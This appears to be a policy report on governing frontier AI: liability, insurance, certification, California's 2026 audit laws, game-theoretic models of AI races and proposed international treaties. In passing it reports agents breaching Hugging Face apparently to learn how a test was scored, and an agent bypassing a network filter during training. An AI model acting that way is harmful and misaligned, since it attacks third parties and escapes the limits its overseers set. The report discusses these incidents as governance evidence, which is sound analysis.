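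The nuclear record is good evidence that insurers can estimate the risk of rare disasters, but weaker evidence that they can manage it without the state, because Congress capped the liability of American nuclear operators and a federal regulator licenses and inspects every plant. Trout says that insurance won't work well for AI without help from public policy. He works for an insurance start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, although he did the research before he joined. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will set prices in ways that make AI firms safer, and Trout supplies some evidence for their view. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This may have reduced the insurer's costs, but the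 client didn't learn how to prevent another attack.

### Paying people in advance

Insurance against human extinction would be worthless because nobody would be left to make a claim, so an insurer could sell it for almost nothing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, has therefore proposed "apocalypse insurance", under which a developer would have to pay everyone for the risk before imposing it. Soares presents this as a libertarian idea and argues that imposing a risk you can't cover is a kind of theft.

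Charging for expected harm in advance deals with the judgment-proof problem. The firm in the example can't pay $1 trillion after a disaster, but it can pay the expected harm of $1 billion beforehand. The $100 million precaution would reduce the charge to $500 million, so the firm would take it. The table applies each rule to the same firm and precaution.

| Rule | What the precaution saves the firm | Does the firm take it? |
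|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $5 million | No |
| Punitive damages, 20% chance of a near miss | $500 million | Yes, if the court lowers the award to match the lower risk |
| Punitive damages, 1% chance of a near miss | About $5 million | No |
| $50 billion of insurance | $30 million | No |
| Insurance for the whole loss | $500 million | Yes, if an insurer could pay |
| Payment in advance | $500 million | Yes, if somebody can set the price |

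The hard part is setting the price. A payment of $1 billion shared among eight billion people is about 12 cents each, and nobody could negotiate with all of them or respect every refusal. Some authority would have to decide how likely the disaster was, collect the money and stop developers who didn't pay, so the scheme looks more like a worldwide tax than a market. It would amount to a ban where the risk was extinction, because a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone would cost the developer $8 trillion even if each life were valued at $1 million. Soares does not expect the world to manage any of this and advocates a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, enforced by states.

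### Certification in exchange for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. The attraction is that specialists who know the technology would write the standards and could revise them faster than a legislature could.

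Protection from lawsuits is worth only as much as those lawsuits would have cost the developer. The judgment-proof firm expects to pay $10 million for the catastrophe, so it wouldn't spend $100 million on the precaution to win protection from that claim alone. It might if it also expected many smaller claims that it could afford to pay. Ball's scheme therefore needs fairly strong liability law, or developers will have little reason to join. Victims also give up their claims, so the certifier's standards have to be good enough to replace the courts.

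When certifiers compete for developers who choose and pay them, a strict certifier will lose business to a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could switch to a competitor. Concern for reputation is a weak check on leniency when disasters are too rare to expose bad work. Government oversight is supposed to prevent leniency, but officials must then be able to recognise a lenient certificate, which brings back some of the knowledge problem that private certification was meant to solve.

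### What California enacted

California's bill SB 813 came close to Ball's bargain, but the central part was later dropped. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. An early draft, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave certified developers an affirmative defence, which could defeat a claim even if the victim proved the rest of the case. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to rebut, and that presumption was then removed too.

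Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final bill on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) creates state-designated auditors called independent verification organisations, but does not require developers to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a company's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls this phrase's exact meaning unclear and suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Compared with Ball's scheme, the law lets victims keep their claims but gives developers less to gain from an audit.

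A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, auditors must register with the state before selling or conducting the audits it covers, and the state can remove those who break the rules. Both laws also include safeguards against leniency. A designated auditor may accept payment from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. Registered auditors may not take on a client if they have an interest that would impair their objectivity. An earlier draft in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bans seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. A developer can still replace a strict auditor with a friendlier one the following year.

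The audits also cover less than the word "safety" suggests, examining only the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. In July the bill still included an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went well beyond the legal minimum, but the final law omits it. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), business groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in avoiding audits, but the shortage they described is a good reason to train and register auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework". The audits are optional, however, so companies can still choose to assess themselves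 for now.

Newsom seems to want more. On 18 September he ordered officials to speed up both laws and to report by 16 November on whether verifiers should work inside the leading laboratories. Illinois's legislature had already gone further in the spring, passing a bill to require annual independent audits of developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

### A promise to self-police

The White House accord of 29 September, which President Trump signed with six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, requires less than any of these laws. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and its terms set no legal penalty for a company that breaks it. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI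 self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

The accord could still have some indirect legal effect. American courts accept an industry's usual practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires, so a victim could point to the accord when suing a signatory that had no working controls. But this helps only a victim who can identify the developer, prove that the missing control caused the harm and collect the damages.

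### The breach at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

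This is about as easy a case as private law will get. Hugging Face was the direct victim and knew it within days. It had a clear right to keep intruders out of its systems, OpenAI admitted the connection, and OpenAI could surely afford to pay for investigating and repairing the damage. The two companies could bargain directly, as Coase imagined, and settle in private, so outsiders might never learn whether OpenAI paid anything. Ball's protection would not have applied, because no customer had misused anything.

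The breach was also the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. Ordinary damages would cover only the repair bill, which would be a very poor measure of the harm several hundred cooperating agents might do to a hospital network.

OpenAI changed its conduct well before a court could have decided a claim. It contained the agents, built the simulated test described earlier and, according to *Path to Astra*, paused part of its training. It announced the pause on 18 August, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry only in September, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. So neither a judgment nor that inquiry can have caused the first changes, although OpenAI may have feared both. It also had commercial reasons to act, since customers won't trust agents that attack strangers, and a company that can't control its agents can't rely on its own test results.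 The episode is reasonable evidence that reputation and self-interest can move a developer quickly after a public failure. It is much weaker evidence about liability, because the threat of a lawsuit was only one of several pressures and had not prevented the breach.

Both companies also do business in the United States, so American courts can reach both. A victim would find it much harder to recover damages from a developer in a country that ignored American judgments, and foreign courts usually treat a government's military acts as immune from suit. Insurance and certification have the same limit, because a developer that the courts cannot reach has little liability and so little reason to buy protection from it. The firm in the example might be willing to pay for its $100 million precaution if the law made all its competitors do the same, but no single country's law can do that.

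## The coordination argument for international rules

A developer's own caution does not restrain its competitors. If it holds back a dangerous model for three months while they carry on, it loses customers and another developer releases a dangerous model anyway. A government that restrains its own companies or army has the same problem with foreign ones. Because the serious competitors are under different governments, people who favour international rules conclude that restraint will not last unless it binds all of them.

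This is a coordination problem in the broad sense that each party makes a sensible choice separately, but the result is worse for all of them than one they could have reached together. Some of these problems can be solved by only giving the parties a reason to trust each other, but others are much harder and require inspections and penalties. Simple game theory helps tell these cases apart.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

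Suppose two developers or two states each choose whether to hold back a dangerous kind of AI or race to develop it. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for each side.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

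Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner might lose control of what it builds. If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too (3 against 2). If B races, A still prefers to race (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so A should hold back if p is above one half.

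An agreement in a stag hunt needs no penalties, only enough assurance to keep both sides above that 50 per cent. Wagman (2026) likewise argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think the competition between the U.S. and China is closer to a stag hunt than to a race. They see part of the reward for cooperating as avoiding mistakes, such as escalation because one side overestimates the threat from the other.

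*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works out when this is so for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If nobody builds it, nothing changes. If one side builds it alone, there is a probability p of a disaster that costs that side D, and otherwise the side gains W. Building alone is worse than a mutual pause when pD is greater than (1 − p)W, so the game becomes a stag hunt once

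*p > W / (W + D).*

If disaster is as bad as winning is good, p has to exceed 50 per cent. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. It does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a side whose rival has paused cannot lose.

This argument usefully corrects the common claim that racing is simply rational, but it depends on two conditions. First, both governments have to see the danger this way. If one of them thinks the risk is negligible, it will race whatever happens, and the other, knowing this, will race too. Second, the disaster has to hit whoever builds the system. That is plausible for an AI that escapes human control, but much less so for a hacking tool that works as its army intended. A model that helps criminals lies in between, since they may attack the country that made it. The same two governments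 could therefore be in a stag hunt over runaway agents and a prisoner's dilemma over military AI, so an agreement on military AI should be harder to reach.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Restraint is rational in a stag hunt if each country expects the other to reciprocate. It can also be rational in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but not in one played only once.

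### What repetition and detection change

When the same parties meet repeatedly, each can punish the other for cheating. Suppose each side holds back until it sees the other race, and then races forever. Suppose also that cheating takes k rounds to detect. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the value now of a payoff of 1 in the next round. If d is 0.9, that payoff is worth 0.9 now.

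A cheater gets 5 instead of 3 until the other side notices, and 1 instead of 3 ever after. It gains 2 in each of the first k rounds and loses 2 in every later one. Adding up the discounted gains and losses shows that holding back is at least as good as cheating when

*d^k ≥ 0.5.*

If cheating is detected after one round, d has to be at least 0.5. If detection takes four rounds, d has to be at least about 0.84, and if it takes twelve, about 0.94. If rounds last three months and detection takes four of them, each side must value payoffs a year away at least half as much as payoffs today. Most governments should be able to meet this condition. But d also reflects the chance that the contest will end, so a company that expects somebody to win the AI race within a year or two may have a low d even if its managers are patient.

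Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out a serious weakness in this reasoning, which is that a single violation might make the violator too powerful for anyone to retaliate against. Let q be the chance that a cheater wins outright before anyone notices and then keeps its payoff of 5 permanently. The condition becomes (1 − q)d^k ≥ 0.5. With q at 0.2 and detection after four rounds, d has to rise from 0.84 to about 0.89. With q at 0.5, no amount of patience is enough. People who expect AI to give its first owner a decisive and permanent lead therefore have good reason to doubt that the threat of retaliation will hold an agreement together. The objection is much weaker for those who expect rivals to catch up.

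Slow detection alone can ruin an agreement. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said of a deal with China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press report *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). If he is right, cheating is never detected (k is infinite) and is always the better choice. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* claims instead that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. Their case for restraint depends on that claim much more than on game theory.

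A penalty can also change the payoffs directly. In the table, a penalty of more than 2 on any side that races makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of the cheating, the penalty has to be more than 4. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. He therefore thinks the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The threat would make racing less attractive to China, but the United States would have to hold back as well, or the threat would just be a way to win the race.

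### When caution costs speed

In these games a side either races or holds back, but real developers also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

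A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth se. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. For μ = 1, the risk of disaster is as follows.

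| Number of teams | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

In the model, lower enmity always reduces the risk, and so does a higher μ, which means that skill matters more relative to haste. Extra teams usually increase the risk, but supporters of competition could cite an exception. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With μ at 6 and enmity at half its maximum, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent.

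The most surprising result is that transparency can increase the risk. If every team knows every other team's capability, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, and it takes very few precautions in a close race. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, this knowledge raises the risk from 50 to 67 per cent. Publishing each company's progress may help inspectors catch cheats under an agreement, but without one it may just show the leader how little it can do for safety without losing the race.

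These percentages are not estimates of the actual danger, because nobody has measured μ or e, and the model assumes a single race with one winner, whose precautions are the only ones that matter. The model is more useful for showing which changes should reduce the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, merging them into joint projects, and steering research towards methods where rushing gains a team little.

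### Twenty careful developers

The problem can also arise without rivalry, among people who all want what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who each have the power to take an action that would affect all the others. If each acts on her own judgment, someone will take the action more often than is best, because only one person needs to misjudge it.

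Suppose that 20 developers each have a model that would be harmful to publish, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, which leaves a 64 per cent chance that at least one publishes. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a single release is enough to defeat the other developers' restraint. This can happen even when every developer has good intentions. Anthropic withheld Mythos and Zhipu published its own model two months later, and each may have believed it was doing the right thing.

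Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that they concede history does not clearly support the principle. A good argument against giving every country a veto is that it could lead to excessive caution. If a harmless model needed the consent of all 20 developers, and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, at least one would veto it 64 per cent of the time.

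*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people wrongly treat the curse as an inherent flaw of all agents. A developer who knows about it can demand stronger evidence before publishing. However, to reduce the combined risk in the example to 5 per cent, each developer would have to cut its error rate from 5 per cent to about 0.26 per cent, and the least careful developer is the least likely to try. A majority vote would work much better, since more than half of the developers would hardly ever make the same mistake independently. But real developers read the same research and may well make the same mistakes, and a vote is useful only if the developers who lose it have to comply.

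### The limits of norms and national laws

Scientists and companies have sometimes restricted their own work without a law requiring it. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a colleague not to publish the idea of a plutonium bomb. In 1975, after a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety measures for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues take such cases seriously, but think that "subnational" governance, by professions and companies rather than states, will be too weak for the most powerful AI.

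Professional self-regulation is expected to work when people in a field agree on what the rules are for, and when the pursuit of profit or national security doesn't outweigh the fear of losing colleagues' respect. Asilomar met these conditions fairly well, because the moratorium was always going to be short and scientists were the keenest to end it. But the norms that followed did not prevent the birth of gene-edited babies, and a later Asilomar conference on AI produced principles but no concrete measures to contain risk. Professional disapproval is unlikely to stop anyone from developing a technology that could make a company very rich or shift the balance of power between states.

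Emery-Xu and colleagues view national laws more favorably, at least for regulating how people use AI. If one country protects its citizens' privacy and another does not, most of the harm falls on the second country's citizens. However, a country that restricts only its own development of military technology is more like one that disarms alone and hopes for world peace. National laws also often exempt national security work, where much of the danger lies.

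The coordination argument is a good argument that private and national rules leave a gap, but it doesn't show that international rules can fill it. Emery-Xu and colleagues criticize international rules about as strongly as they criticize the alternatives.

| International arrangement | Main objections |
|---|---|
| A few powers keep the technology and stop it spreading | The members can still race each other, excluded countries resent the arrangement, and powerful states overlook their friends' violations |
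| States accept limits, and somebody checks on them | Major powers have never done this for a powerful weapon they could not replace, and checks must catch cheating early enough to stop it |
| One international body controls the most advanced AI | A similar American plan for nuclear technology failed in 1946, and a state might capture the body |
| One country gets so far ahead that it sets the rules | Nobody else has consented, and everything depends on the winner's restraint |

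The historical claim about limits is the most damaging for supporters of a treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that states gave up biological weapons because they were of little military use beside nuclear ones, and that the United States left a treaty restricting missile defences once the technology began to look workable. But their list of treaties also includes the Chemical Weapons Convention, which they describe as having an intrusive verification regime. Their claim holds only if armies could replace chemical weapons fairly easily.

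Emery-Xu and colleagues also worry that limits could make matters worse by keeping competitors close together. If the agreement then collapsed, more of them would be near a breakthrough and tempted to drop their precautions. An article in Lawfare argues instead that a truce makes more sense the closer two superpowers are, because it can help them reach transformative AI at around the same time and so preserve the balance of power. Both arguments could be right, since a close race makes an agreement more valuable and its failure more harmful. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that verified limits would be easier to agree on before anyone pulls far ahead. Overall, they find a club of powers the most feasible option, but say it is too soon to know which arrangement would work best.

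### Commons that people govern themselves

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, showed that people can solve coordination problems without a central authority or private ownership. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that looked after shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals, some of them for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the common pasture than they could feed through the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for their starting places and moved to the next place each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. If a fisher stayed too long, the one whose turn was next would notice.

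Ostrom found that the lasting arrangements shared several features. It was clear who could use the resource. The users helped write the rules, which suited local conditions. The people who watched for violations were either users or answerable to them. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. Users had cheap ways to settle disputes, and the government let them organise themselves.

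Frontier AI meets some of these conditions, since the leading developers are few and deal with each other regularly. But OpenAI can't see what Google is training the way a fisher can see a boat in the wrong place. Companies have no authority to fine each other, and an agreement among competitors to slow down might break competition law. Small penalties for early offences also do little when the offence is publishing a model that nobody can recall. Ostrom gives supporters of private governance a precedent, but the communities she studied did a lot of monitoring and punishing, and AI developers would have to build most of that from scratch.

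Reputation is another possible substitute for international rules. In the payoff table, a developer that races alone gets 5. If it then loses customers and its payoff falls by more than 2, racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt. OpenAI's quick changes after the Hugging Face breach suggest that this pressure is real. However, customers have to learn about the carelessness and be able to switch to a more careful supplier, and there won't be one if every developer is racing. An army that wants a secret weapon is also unlikely to drop a supplier for building it too fast.

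### Does talk of a race create the race?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead of its rivals. He thinks that even if AI development were an arms race, dropping the rules would not make a country safer, and that when every country drops them, all end up more exposed. He does not examine whether there is a race, although he cites scholars who dispute it, such as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, 2025 manuscript).

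One of his reasons is that leads do not last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. If this continues, the payoff from racing alone is much less than 5, because the rival soon has the same technology. That makes the game more like a stag hunt and makes a cheater less likely to win outright before anyone notices. But benchmark scores are a fairly rough guide to military advantage, and a lead of a few months might be enough for a cyberattack.

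He also argues that good regulation costs little, citing a review which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. If the same is true of AI safety rules, a country can adopt them without waiting for others, which weakens the case for an international agreement. The comparison is more convincing for incident reports and audits than for a pause in training, which directly delays the product.

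Talk of a race can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt, where each side holds back only if it thinks the other probably will. It makes little difference in a prisoner's dilemma, since both sides would race anyway. According to the Associated Press, Trump has said repeatedly that the country which leads in AI "wins", and that regulation could help China overtake America. A Chinese official who thinks he means this has less reason to expect American restraint, and so to recommend restraint at home. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said the same week that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI, which is easy to say but at least encourages each side to expect restraint.

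### What the companies did in 2026

Some of the best evidence for the coordination argument comes from Anthropic, which had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the racing model with public information, where the winner's safety depends on how far ahead it is.

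Later in the year, however, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work, although no rule required it. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's agents got past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. The company then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any use of tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model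 after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

These pauses show that companies sometimes hold back while their rivals continue. But they were mostly responses to agents that did not stay within their limits. Such agents endanger the company that runs them, so a developer has reason to stop and fix them whatever its competitors do. The pauses are much weaker evidence of whether a company would give up a model that worked as intended but that other people could misuse. Anthropic's handling of Mythos is better evidence on that question, and there the company delayed wide access but did not give up the model.

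The companies' own proposals also fit the coordination argument fairly well. On 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Admitting evaluators does little to weaken a company against its competitors. Slowing down alone would weaken it much more, and neither company undertook to do so for the long term. They asked others to join them in slowing down, as the prisoner's dilemma predicts.

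A sceptic could reply, as critics of Amodei's "cartel" do, that established companies have an interest in rules that hold back their challengers. This motive is hard to distinguish from a sincere wish for mutual restraint, because either would lead a company to ask for rules that bind everybody. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that his company had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

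The Associated Press notes that Anthropic and OpenAI call for cooperation with China on safety, but both restrict access to their products there and want the United States to keep its lead. To Beijing, a slowdown that preserves the American lead may look more like holding back alone, with its payoff of 0, than mutual restraint, with its payoff of 3.

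## Broad treaties and narrow bans proposed for AI

People who want international rules for AI disagree about what the rules should cover. Some want states to limit the development of the most capable systems, whatever their intended use. Others expect states to break such limits, so they would seek agreement to ban only a few especially dangerous uses and rely on domestic transparency rules and stronger defences for the rest.

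### Why some people want to limit development

The first group worries mainly about superintelligence. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* points out that international security assumes humans control the most dangerous weapons. A superintelligent system could pursue its own objectives, so the country that built it might be unable to direct it against anyone. Developers hope to prevent this through alignment research, which tries to make AI do what people want. The article argues that AI's capabilities are growing much faster than understanding of how to control them, and concludes that governments should prohibit superintelligence altogether. On this view, rules about how the system is used would come too late, because it would be dangerous as soon as it existed.

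Such a treaty has to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it, when nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do. Many designs therefore limit the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance. This amount is counted in floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic on a chip.

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, published one of the most detailed texts, a draft agreement, in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains how it would operate. States would forbid training above a threshold, which the full draft sets at 10^24 operations. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would have to report its code, data and estimated computing to an international technical body, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run on site. The body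 would then monitor the run. To protect trade secrets, its staff would look at data under supervision inside the developer's facility. Members of an Executive Council could veto the body's decisions.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and the treaty would ban new runs even a tenth of that size. To make the ban enforceable, the draft requires states to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in monitored facilities. At roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip during training, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the higher one, while 100,000 would pass the higher one in about seven hours.

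*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes its numbers as best guesses that need further study and suggests that a real treaty might leave them out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), for example, leaves the details of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

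A limit on computing becomes less useful if researchers find ways to train dangerous models with less of it, so these drafts also restrict research, though compliance is harder to check. *Article IX*, on the same website, mentions that David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. Governments could keep track of a group that small, but Luan was counting people he would trust to run an enormous project, and many more might be able to discover a more efficient method. The commentary also suggests that states could treat deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

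A state that persisted would first face trade restrictions. If these failed, members could sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, attack them, even if it had not joined the treaty. This is the most worrying part of the design, because attacking a nuclear power's data centres could start the kind of war that arms control is supposed to prevent.

The main reason to join such a treaty is self-preservation. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its enemies, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builder along with everyone else. A government that believes this is in a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do too. A government that doesn't believe it would see joining only as a very large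 sacrifice.

### Less drastic treaties and a détente

Other designs would let frontier development continue under supervision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) starts with national rules, such as approval before a large training run and reports on how data centres are used. An International AI Agency would monitor the national regulators, and states without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. This would make chips a chokepoint, a scarce input that dangerous activity requires and few suppliers control.

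*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would require strict oversight above a computing threshold. Auditors would examine the models and how developers secure their information and run their companies. A network of national AI safety institutes could then pause a project if it found the risk unacceptable.

| Design | What it limits | Who checks | What a violator faces | Why a state might join |
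|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Large training runs, large groups of chips and some research | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Trade restrictions, then sabotage or force | Fear of a system nobody can control |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Frontier development without approved national regulation | National regulators, monitored by an international agency | Loss of access to advanced chips | To buy those chips |
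| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Projects above a computing threshold that fail their audits | A network of AI safety institutes | An order to pause | Assurance that rivals face the same audits |

Belfield's proposal gives most states a much more practical reason to join than MIRI's does, since a government can want chips without believing in superintelligence. But the threat of withholding chips is weakest against a country that can make its own or smuggle them in, and China is working hard to make its own. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty requires less sacrifice than MIRI's draft, but it depends on auditors recognising danger in time.

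Martin and Kelly published their own model on 18 November 2026. It would set verifiable, independently auditable limits on both the development and deployment of frontier AI, and states would join to secure mutual restraint.

The historian Niall Ferguson reaches a similar conclusion from the history of nuclear brinkmanship and arms control. As Koonin summarises his Hoover Institution paper, Ferguson thinks the unconstrained races between companies and between superpowers are dangerous enough to justify moving rapidly to a US-China détente built on AI arms control. Détente was the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The two countries signed their first strategic arms agreement in May 1972, while still backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War.

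The 1972 US-Soviet agreement to limit missile launchers shows that rivals can agree on arms. It is less helpful in showing what they could agree on about AI, because each side could count the other's launchers from satellites. Détente also gave way to badly strained relations by the end of the 1970s.

### Koonin's three problems

Koonin thinks all broad treaties face three obstacles, which he calls the verification, self-interest and beneficial-applications problems.

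Koonin argues that compliance would be hard to verify because AI leaves too little for inspectors to find. Nuclear weapons require enrichment plants and special materials, and testing them produces detectable tremors. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but someone may notice an order for dangerous DNA, a large animal trial or a campaign to vaccinate the attacker's own population. Koonin sees no equivalent signs for AI. He adds that AI is making biological weapons harder to control because it can design new sequences that existing screening databases might not recognise.

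His self-interest problem is that countries keep agreements when doing so requires little sacrifice and break them otherwise. He cites climate agreements, which have achieved far less than intended. The temptation to break an agreement should be stronger with AI, since a country that falls behind loses military power as well as income, and it should grow as AI becomes more decisive in war. This argument is close to the prisoner's dilemma, so it is much weaker where breaking an agreement endangers the country that breaks it.

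The third problem is that AI is useful to so many people. A state that gives up nuclear weapons denies its citizens very little, but one that limits AI may deny them better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields. Koonin expects doctors, farmers and software developers to press governments to lift the limits, and doubts that any could resist them for long.

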